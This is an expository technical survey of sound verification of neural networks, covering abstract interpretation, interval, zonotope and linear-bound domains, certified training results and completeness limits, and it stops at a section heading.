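# Sound safety guarantees from coarse abstractions of neural networks

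## What makes an abstraction sound

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a set. Testing can settle such statements only when the set is small enough to run the network on every input. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits might take images of 784 pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey. If every pixel in a picture of a 7 may get lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, each has at least 26 possible values, and the picture has more than 10^1,100 variants, which is too many to test.

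A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, replaces the network, its inputs or its arithmetic with an abstraction, which is something simpler that includes every behaviour of the original. The abstraction is an over-approximation because it may also include behaviours that the original lacks. If none of the abstraction's behaviours are unsafe, none of the original's are either, however crude the abstraction. But with a crude abstraction, the verifier fails to prove many true statements.

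The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for ordinary computer programs. A trained network is also a program, and a simple one in that it usually has no loops.

### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and passes the result, Wx + b, through a nonlinear function. Training fixes W and b, so the verifier treats them as constants. In a ReLU network, the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each position in a layer's output is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

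Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and computes:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1

The network picks the class with the larger output. On the input (0.3, 0.4), the outputs are o₀ = 1.2 and o₁ = 0.4, so it picks class 0.

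A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs, called the precondition, and a condition the output must meet on all of them, called the postcondition. The most studied kind is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the classification. Here, each input can move by up to 0.3, so x₁ ranges over [0, 0.6] and x₂ over [0.1, 0.7], and o₀ > o₁ must hold for every input in these ranges.

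The specification holds. We have o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆, and on the allowed inputs x₅ is at most 1.3 and x₆ is at least 0, so the difference is at least 0.2. This argument already uses an abstraction, because it replaces x₅ and x₆ with a bound on each and leaves out how the two vary together.

A specification can cover more than the neighbourhood of one input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. A specification can also cover two networks at once, for instance by requiring a small, fast network to give the same labels as the large one it replaces. Albarghouthi points out that the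 two networks almost certainly won't agree on every conceivable image, since most combinations of pixels are noise, so one should require agreement only near a chosen set of real images. Nobody can write down a specification of the full task. For example, there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, so verifiers check narrower conditions that a good cat recogniser should meet.

### Computing with sets

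Let S be the set of allowed inputs, f(S) the set of outputs the network f produces on them, and Ψ the set of acceptable outputs. The specification holds exactly when f(S) ⊆ Ψ, but f(S) is hard to compute precisely. For ReLU networks and robustness specifications, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether the specification holds, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

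Abstract interpretation works on two levels. The concrete level contains sets of numbers, and the abstract level contains short descriptions of those sets, called abstract elements. The abstraction map α takes a concrete set to a description that covers it, and the concretization map γ takes a description to the set of all numbers that fit it. For example, if the descriptions are signs, then α({−5, −1}) is "negative", and γ("negative") is the set of all numbers below zero. Applying α and then γ adds infinitely many numbers in this example, but it never loses any of the original ones, so C ⊆ γ(α(C)) for every concrete set C.

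In the Cousots' original setting, α picks the smallest description that covers the set. The families of shapes used for neural networks often have no smallest covering shape. For example, one can always tighten a polygon around a disc by cutting off a corner. Singh and colleagues therefore require only that the description cover the whole set.

Each operation of the network now needs an abstract version that acts on descriptions. If the descriptions are signs, abstract multiplication is exact. A negative number times a positive number is always negative, and knowing their sizes would not improve that answer. But a negative number plus a positive number can have any sign, so abstract addition has to return "unknown", which is sound because it covers every number, but uninformative. For example, −5 plus 2 is negative, but the signs alone are not enough to show this. The sizes were lost when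 signs replaced the numbers, and without them "unknown" is the best answer addition can give.

The general requirement on an abstract operation f# is that, for every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The abstract operation f# is sound if applying the true operation f to anything that a describes always gives a result that fits the description f#(a). Authors often leave out γ and write this condition as f(S) ⊆ f#(S).

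Tracking only the signs of values is about as coarse as a useful abstraction gets, but this is enough to prove something about the small network above. On the allowed inputs, x₁ is non-negative and x₂ is positive. So x₃ is positive, but the sign of x₄ is unknown because x₄ is a non-negative number minus a positive one. After the ReLUs, x₅ is positive and x₆ is non-negative, because a ReLU never outputs anything below zero. Then o₀ is the sum of a positive number, a non-negative number and 0.5, so it is positive. This proof covers every non-negative x₁ and every positive x₂, not just those in the original square of inputs. The same calculation leaves the sign of o₁ unknown, so signs cannot establish that o₀ > o₁, although it is true.

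### Why sound steps make a sound whole

A network is a long chain of operations, and checking the soundness condition for the whole chain at once would be hopeless. It is also unnecessary. Suppose the network applies f and then g, that f# and g# are sound, and that the description a covers the input set S. A larger set of inputs can only produce a larger set of outputs, so f(S) ⊆ f(γ(a)), and the soundness of f# puts f(γ(a)) inside γ(f#(a)). The description f#(a) therefore covers f(S). Now repeat the argument with f(S) as the input set and g as the operation:

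g(f(S)) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The same step works for any number of layers, and for graphs with branches, as long as we process each operation after the ones that produce its inputs.

Chaining steps that are each exact does not always give an exact result. Albarghouthi shows this with a network that takes x, computes −x, and adds the two, so its output is always 0. Suppose x ranges over [0, 1] and we describe each value by an interval. Negation gives [−1, 0], which is exact. Adding [0, 1] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 1], which would also be exact if the two numbers were unrelated. Because one is always the negative of the other, this interval is far too wide, though it is still sound because it contains 0. In a deep network, this imprecision can build up from layer to layer, which is why much of the field's effort goes into descriptions that preserve relations between neurons.

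Because sound operations compose, the designer of a verifier needs one proof per kind of operation instead of one per network. Some of these proofs are short. Interval addition, for example, is sound because if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then x + y lies between l + l′ and u + u′. Proofs for richer abstractions are laborious, and experts have mostly written them by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita et al., 2025) automates these proofs with a procedure called ProveSound. The designer writes the abstract operations in a small special-purpose language, and ProveSound turns the soundness condition for each into a formula that an off-the-shelf logic solver can check for networks of any architecture. ProveSound checks only the mathematics of the method, so it would not catch a mistake in the thousands of lines of ordinary code that later implement it.

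*TorchLean* (2026) addresses that gap by defining neural networks inside Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It uses the induction just described to derive soundness for a whole network from soundness for each operation. The bounds apply to the same definition of the network that the software executes, so there is no separate translation for the verifier that could introduce an error.

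### Sound, complete and exact

Papers do not use the terms "sound" and "complete" uniformly. Here, a verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true specification of the kind it handles. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) links the lack of each property to a type of error. An unsound tool may pass a faulty program, and an incomplete tool may raise a false alarm about a correct one. The paper gives debugging as an example of an unsound method, because it leaves out some executions.

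No automatic tool can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on all programs, because the underlying question is undecidable. This limit doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. A network with n ReLUs therefore splits into at most 2ⁿ cases, and within each case it is a linear function. A complete verifier can in principle check every case, but a network with only 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

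An abstraction, by contrast, is exact if the bounds it gives on the output equal the true ones. This can be confusing because "complete" is also used for exactness in the theory of abstract interpretation. Singh and colleagues call an abstract domain, meaning a family of descriptions such as signs or intervals, complete for an operation if some abstract version of that operation returns exactly the true set of results. Later in the same work, they call a verifier complete if it either proves a property or produces a counterexample. A complete verifier can rely on a very inexact abstraction if it responds to each failure by splitting the problem into smaller cases and trying again. An inexact abstraction can also be enough to prove a particular specification, as signs were for o₀ > 0.

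### What carries over to the original

Suppose the verifier ends with a description whose concretization B covers f(S). If B ⊆ Ψ, then f(S) ⊆ Ψ. So any property of the form "every behaviour satisfies this" that holds for the over-approximation also holds for the original, however much larger B is than f(S).

A failed proof does not show that the network violates the specification. If B contains an unacceptable output, the network may be able to produce it, or the abstraction may have added it. In the sign analysis, for example, "unknown" allows o₁ to be 1,000, but its true value never exceeds 1.6 on the allowed inputs. An input that violates the specification in the abstraction but not in the original network is called a spurious counterexample. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, a 2019 paper on making such analyses more precise, therefore treats a failed proof as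 inconclusive and as a sign that the abstraction is too coarse. Running a suspected counterexample through the real network shows whether that input violates the specification, and refinement methods begin with this check.

Unlike a sound abstraction, testing covers only some of the network's behaviours and adds none that the network lacks. Any failure it finds is therefore real, but passing every test proves nothing about the inputs that weren't tested.

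If an approximation is close only on average, neither kind of conclusion transfers. Suppose a small network g imitates f with a tiny average error over S, and g is proved safe on all of S. Changing f inside a small enough region can make it behave arbitrarily badly there while keeping the average error as low as before. The proof about g is still valid, but f is now unsafe. A bound on the worst error does allow a safety proof to carry over. If each output of f stays within δ of the matching output of g on every input in S, then the gap between two outputs differs by at most 2δ between the networks. So if g's correct output always leads by more than 2δ, f's correct output always leads too. This works because g together with an error band of width δ on either side is an over-approximation of f.

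### Where abstraction can enter

Verifiers abstract five different things, sometimes several in one proof. One abstraction can validly be applied to another because, as Cousot notes, the abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction.

A verifier often abstracts the input set first. For example, all rotations of a photograph by up to ten degrees form a curved set in the space of pixel values, which a verifier may enclose in a box or another shape with flat sides. It then abstracts the activations, as in the sign example. Practical tools do this with intervals, zonotopes or linear bounds. A verifier can also abstract the network itself by merging neurons into a smaller network whose outputs bound those of the original.

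Rounding error is easy to overlook. Proofs usually treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. Bounds proved for real arithmetic may not hold for rounded arithmetic, so a sound analysis has to widen them by the largest error that rounding could cause.

Language models also have a tree of possible outputs. When a model samples text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each possible token starts a new branch, and the number of complete texts grows exponentially with length. A verifier can leave most of the tree unexplored and still bound the probability of a harmful text. If the model produces a certain opening with probability 0.001, all the texts that begin that way have a combined probability of 0.001. Counting them all as harmful gives an upper bound, so any error overstates the risk.

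## Tracking sets of activations with intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Tracking only signs was not enough to prove that o₀ > o₁ in the small network above, because signs leave out the magnitudes of the values. Practical verifiers use abstract domains that track magnitudes, and most of these domains also track some relations between neurons.

Affine layers, which compute Wx + b, are easy to handle, but ReLUs are harder. Suppose the verifier has bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on a ReLU's input x. If l ≥ 0, the output y equals x, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so the ReLU is linear on [l, u] in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and its graph bends at zero. The commonly used domains describe only convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points, so they cannot describe the bent graph exactly. They replace it with a relaxation, a larger set that contains the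 whole graph.

A network with one input is enough to compare the main domains:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

For positive x, the first term is x and the second is 0. For negative x, the first term is 0 and the second is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, and its true output range is [0, 1]. Both ReLUs are unstable because their inputs, x and −x, each range over [−1, 1].

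### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and passes them through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to an affine layer range from c − r to c + r, the smallest box containing every output has centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is [0, u] if the ReLU is unstable. Each affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, so the analysis takes about twice as much computation as running the network on one input.

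In the example, each ReLU has the output interval [0, 1], and adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't encode that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

The result also depends on which quantity the verifier bounds. For the small network from the previous section, Singh and colleagues find that o₀ lies in [0.6, 2.3] and o₁ in [−1.3, 1.6]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them does not prove that o₀ > o₁. But the verifier can merge the comparison into the last layer and bound o₀ − o₁ directly. Intervals then give the earlier lower bound of 0.2, which proves the specification. Verifiers usually bound such differences for this reason.

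### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aᵣεᵣ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1].

The same symbol can appear in the expressions for many neurons, so a zonotope can represent how those neurons vary together. Zonotopes handle affine layers exactly because a weighted sum of these expressions has the same form. To get a neuron's interval, the verifier sums the absolute values of the symbols' coefficients. The interval extends that far on either side of a₀.

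AI2, a verifier that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, takes the ReLUs of a layer one after another. For each of them it works out the negative and the positive case separately and then encloses both results in one shape. DeepZ, from the same year, has a single formula that it can apply to all the neurons in a layer at once. With λ = u/(u − l), it bounds an unstable ReLU by

λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l).

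This is a sloping band around the graph. As a zonotope, it is y = λx + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε, where μ = −λl is the height of the band and ε is a new noise symbol.

In the example, x = ε₁ and λ = μ = ½. The two ReLU outputs are 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂ and −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃. When we add them, the ε₁ terms cancel and leave 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which ranges over exactly [0, 1].

Zonotopes can be looser than intervals because the lower edge of the band goes below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. On the small network, the zonotope bound on o₀ − o₁ is about 0.12, which is enough for the proof but weaker than the interval bound of 0.2. Zonotopes also give a looser lower bound on the absolute-value network when x ranges over [−1, 0.5]. The true output range is still [0, 1], but zonotopes give [−0.17, 1] and intervals give [0, 1.5]. Since both are sound, the true range must lie in their intersection,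 which here is exactly [0, 1].

Zonotopes require more computation as networks get deeper, because every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that must be propagated through later layers. They are still used for moderately large networks. For example, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) applies them to text classifiers with up to ten transformer blocks.

### Linear bounds

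CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two names for what is mathematically the same method, linear bound propagation. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. Affine layers are again exact. For an unstable ReLU, the bounds are

αx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l), with α equal to 0 or 1.

The upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α. The usual rule sets α to 1 if u > |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines.

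To turn these functions into numbers, the verifier works backwards from the neuron it wants to bound. It replaces each neuron in the expression with that neuron's own linear bound, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper function wherever the coefficient is positive and the lower function wherever it is negative. This procedure is backsubstitution, and its advantage is that terms can cancel before any ranges go in. In the example, the upper bound is

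y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The rule sets α to 0 for both ReLUs, so the lower bound is 0 and the method recovers [0, 1]. On the small network, the method gives o₀ − o₁ ≥ 0.2, and 0.2 is the true minimum.

Backsubstitution for one neuron takes time proportional to the number of layers and to the square of the layer width. Since the verifier must compute bounds for the ReLUs in every layer, the total time grows with the square of the depth. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and backsubstitutes only from the output, so its time grows linearly with depth.

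Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower bound, because αx ≤ x when x is positive and αx ≤ 0 when x is negative. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes with gradient steps to tighten the final bound. It can stop after any number of steps, since the bound is sound at each one.

Suppose again that x ranges over [−1, 0.5]. The area rule gives ReLU(x) the slope 0 and ReLU(−x) the slope 1, so the lower bound on y is −x, which can be as low as −0.5. In general, slopes α₁ and α₂ give the lower bound (α₁ − α₂)x. If the two slopes are equal, this bound is 0, which is the exact minimum of y. Choosing the slope with the smallest area for each neuron separately can therefore give a loose bound for the whole network.

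### The triangle relaxation and groups of neurons

With linear bounds, the verifier has to choose one lower line. The triangle relaxation keeps both:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ λ(x − l).

These three constraints describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU. Backsubstitution cannot use the extra line, because it replaces each neuron with one expression at a time. Instead, the verifier gives the constraints for the whole network to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest and smallest outputs that satisfy them all. In the star-set verifiers that Singh and colleagues describe, every neuron can require two solver calls to obtain l and u, so this method needs the most computation of the single-neuron methods.

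Even the triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. This matters when two ReLUs cannot both reach their extremes on the same input. Take

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The input to each ReLU ranges over [−2, 2], so each output can be as large as 2. Interval analysis adds these two maxima and gives an upper bound of 4 on y. But the outputs can't both be 2, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and then x₁ − x₂ is 0. The true maximum of y is 2. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU above by a line, and the two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

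A multi-neuron relaxation closes this gap. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. If the group contains both ReLUs in the example, the bound is exactly 2, because a linear function has the same maximum on a convex hull as on the original points. More and larger groups give tighter bounds, but describing a whole layer jointly usually takes exponentially many constraints, so verifiers use small groups.

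The table gives each single-neuron relaxation and its result for the absolute-value network on both input ranges. The true output range is [0, 1] in both columns.

| Domain | Bounds for an unstable ReLU | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 0.5] | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | Two matrix products per affine layer |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l) | [0, 1] | [−0.17, 1] | A new symbol for each unstable ReLU |
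| DeepPoly, CROWN | αx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l), α = 0 or 1 | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | Backsubstitution from every layer |
| α-CROWN | The same, with α tuned between 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Repeated backsubstitution |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ λ(x − l) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Linear programs |

### How much precision a proof needs

For the absolute-value network on [−1, 1], intervals give an upper bound of 2 on y. This proves the specification that y is at most 3, but not the specification that y is at most 1.5, which is also true. To prove the second, the verifier needs one of the other domains.

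The slack in a specification is the distance between the worst value the network can produce and the worst value the specification allows. The true maximum here is 1, so the slack is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Intervals overstate the maximum by 1, so they can verify the first case but not the second. Whenever the slack exceeds a coarse domain's imprecision, that domain is enough, and a tighter one would only add computation. Many verifiers therefore run intervals first and use slower methods only for the specifications that intervals can't prove.

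For robustness, the slack is the margin by which the correct class leads in the worst case. Allowing smaller changes to the input increases this margin and narrows the intervals. On the small network, comparing the separate intervals for o₀ and o₁ fails to prove robustness when each input can move by 0.3, but succeeds once the limit is below about 0.13.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

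A developer can also change the network so that a coarse domain loses less precision on it. Adversarial training, the usual empirical way to train for robustness, does not achieve this. An attack algorithm searches near each training image for a change that raises the loss, and the network trains on the altered image. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 88% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 73% were still classified correctly under a strong suite of attacks. But a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only about 1% of the 500 images De Palma tried.

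Certified training puts the verifier inside the training loop. For each training image, the method propagates the whole set of allowed changes through the current network. It takes the lowest score the correct class could have and the highest score each other class could have, and computes the usual loss from these worst-case scores. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the bounds are sound, this loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss because its attack may miss the worst change.

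When a network is trained and verified with intervals, its provable robustness can nearly match its actual robustness. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024) lists a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with intervals that was proved robust on 55.99% of test images. Attacks failed on 56.10%, so at most about one image in a thousand was robust without a proof.

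The formula for affine layers helps to explain both this success and its drawback. When two affine layers follow each other, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, but intervals give |W₂||W₁|r. The two agree only if no terms cancel when we multiply the matrices. Interval training therefore favours small weights that don't rely on cancellation, which limits what the network can learn. Baader and colleagues also note that no ReLU network computes the absolute value in a form that intervals analyse exactly on every input range.

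### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with a tighter relaxation often gives worse networks, even though it penalises fewer behaviours that the network doesn't have. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each of five relaxations, and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the full range. Training and certifying with intervals gave proofs for 86.8% of test images, against 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for DeepZ, although CROWN and DeepZ are far tighter than intervals on an ordinary network.

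Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training loss. They prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. But gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss, and tight relaxations often make the loss hard to minimise that way.

One problem is that a linear bound can jump when a parameter changes slightly. Consider y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a trainable parameter. If w is slightly below 0, DeepPoly's area rule sets α to 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is slightly above 0, the rule sets α to 1 and the lower bound is w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound stays at 1 until w reaches 1 and then rises steadily.

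The other problem is sensitivity to the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, but they are ratios of polynomials in δ, because each ReLU's slope λ is itself a ratio of earlier bounds. The possible degree of these polynomials grows exponentially with depth. Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree for just three affine layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. CROWN's bounds are also sensitive to the weights, and they have jumps as well.

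This account fits the rankings, but comparing the five relaxations can't isolate the cause because they differ in several ways at once. Repairing one property at a time didn't isolate it either, because removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, also made it looser. None of the modified relaxations beat intervals.

Balauca and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with an average over random nearby settings, which smooths out jumps and small dips. If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing should make tight relaxations outperform loose ones. On a three-layer MNIST network with input changes of up to 0.1, ordinary gradient descent gave 91.2% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly. With smoothing, intervals fell to 87.0% and DeepPoly rose to 91.5%. The same verifier certified every network, so the difference came from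 training.

A form of smoothing that needs less computation, averaging the gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights, worked on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters. DeepPoly reached 59.3% certified accuracy there, against 56.4% for a leading interval-based method. This is good evidence that optimisation explains much of the paradox, at least when the allowed changes are small. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary interval training still did better, reaching 25.7% against 22.2% for smoothed DeepPoly. DeepPoly also requires too much computation to train the seven-layer networks with the best results, so those are still trained with intervals.

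### What certification costs in accuracy

The most successful methods since then combine adversarial and interval training. One simple loss weights the adversarial loss by 1 − κ and the interval loss by κ. Another method propagates a small box around the attacked image instead of the full set of allowed changes. These training losses are no longer sound upper bounds on the worst case, but the final proofs remain sound because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network.

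*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a second network so that its output on an attacked image matches the teacher's output on the clean one, and adds the interval loss. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with case splitting. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The radius is the largest allowed change to each colour value, as a fraction of its full range. The paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 includes the following results.

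| Training method | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Intervals alone | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The best certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is therefore 65.08%, with a standard accuracy of 79.21%. CC-Dist, which also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, has half a point less certified accuracy but more than two points more standard accuracy. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%.

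They also put the best standard accuracy above 95%, so a network with strong certificates makes several times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Part of that loss comes from making the network robust and part from making its robustness provable. At radius 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher has the same architecture and a standard accuracy of 88.67%, so making the robustness provable lowered standard accuracy by a further 9.5 points, and by almost 20 at 8/255.

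At the larger radius, a different type of network, SortNet, performs best. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input value, so the answer cannot change if the correct class leads by more than twice the radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, because adding a teacher barely helped them there.

Results on harder image sets show that these methods are far from practical use. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, AD-CERT has a standard accuracy of 40.06% and certifies 28.19% of images at a radius of only 1/255.

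More training data helps, with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy for networks that, like SortNet, are built to have limited sensitivity. Data helps more when robustness is tested with attacks instead of proved. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in such tests, trained on 300 million generated images, withstands attacks on 74% of the test set.

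## Where convex abstractions lose exactness

The losses of precision discussed so far occur on particular networks. Several theorems show how much of this loss is unavoidable, even if we can choose the network or use far more computation for the relaxation.

### When a domain is complete for an operation

Let A(S) be the smallest set containing S that a domain can describe. In the account that Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari published in 2000, the domain is complete for an operation f if

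A(f(S)) = A(f(A(S))) for every set S.

The left side applies f to the true set S and then abstracts the result. The right side abstracts S first, so f also acts on the points that the abstraction added. If the two sides agree, those extra points did not loosen the result.

Boxes, the domain used in interval bound propagation, are complete for a ReLU layer. ReLU never decreases and acts on each neuron separately, so the tightest bounds on each output depend only on the bounds on its input, which the box stores. But boxes are not complete for most affine layers. For example, let S be the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and let f(x) = x₁ − x₂. Then f is 0 everywhere on S, but the smallest box around S is the unit square, where f ranges over [−1, 1].

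Convex sets, by contrast, are complete for affine layers but not for ReLU layers. An affine layer maps the convex hull of a set S onto the convex hull of the image of S, so no exactness is lost. For a layer of two ReLUs, let S contain only the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer maps them to (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose convex hull is the segment between them. But the hull of S also contains (0, 0), which the layer maps to itself, and (0, 0) is not on that segment. Since a ReLU network alternates affine and ReLU layers, neither domain is complete for all of its operations.

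Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues explain in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* that a domain that is complete for two operations is also complete for one followed by the other. The earlier example of x + (−x), where exact interval steps gave a loose result, is consistent with this because interval addition is exact on boxes but not complete. Completeness requires the two sides to agree on every set, including the segment of pairs (x, −x), which is not a box.

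*Elusive but Coverable* (2026) points out that completeness depends only on the operation and the domain. If completeness fails, a better formula for the abstract operation cannot restore it, so the domain or the network has to change. Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari showed that, for every computable operation, the domain has a smallest extension that restores completeness. But Bruni and colleagues warn that this extension is often far too detailed to use and may contain every concrete set.

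A verifier handles only one input set, so Bruni and colleagues study local completeness, which requires the equation to hold only for a chosen S. For example, the absolute value of an odd integer is at least 1. The smallest interval around all odd integers also contains 0, so interval analysis wrongly allows an output of 0. If the inputs are the negative odd integers, the analysis gives the correct lower bound of 1.

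### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) studied methods that relax each neuron separately, including intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN. The triangle is the tightest such relaxation of a ReLU, so the linear program built from triangles gives the best bound that any of these methods can reach.

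Dual methods have the same limit. They keep the true ReLUs but allow the network's equations to be violated, and they minimise the output plus a penalty for each violation, equal to the violation times a multiplier. Every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, and the method searches for the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound is the same as the triangle bound, even though the triangle appears nowhere in the dual problem. This is because, once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into a separate one for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function over that neuron's graph. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull, and the convex hull of a ReLU's graph is the triangle.

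They then used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the linear programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This improved only slightly on a faster approximate method. The smallest harmful change that an attack could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could prove safe. Some of this gap may not be due to the relaxation, because attacks can miss the smallest harmful change. But the exact solutions also did little to close the gap to the true error rates in cases where a complete verifier could compute those rates.

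### Intervals can approximate every continuous function

Two networks can compute the same function, but one may be easier to analyse. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both equal 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. When x ranges over [0, 2], interval analysis gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and [0, 1], the true range, for the second.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that interval bounds can get arbitrarily close to exact bounds if we can choose the network. For every continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every input box are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

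The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and approximates each slice with a subnetwork. The subnetwork adds up bumps, which are functions equal to 1 on a rectangle of a fine grid and 0 a little beyond it, and clips the sum to keep its interval within [0, 1]. On a given input box, slices well below the minimum of f output exactly 1, slices well above the maximum output exactly 0, and the slices in between actually range from 0 to 1. At most two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum can be wrong, each contributing an error of at most δ/2. Adding the slices loses no further precision, because every slice rises with f, so they all peak at the same input.

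*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem from ReLU to a broad class of activation functions. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, so if training fails to produce an accurate network that intervals can verify, the cause is the network's size or the optimiser. The theorem does not provide a practical way to build such a network, because even with two grid points per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

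### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

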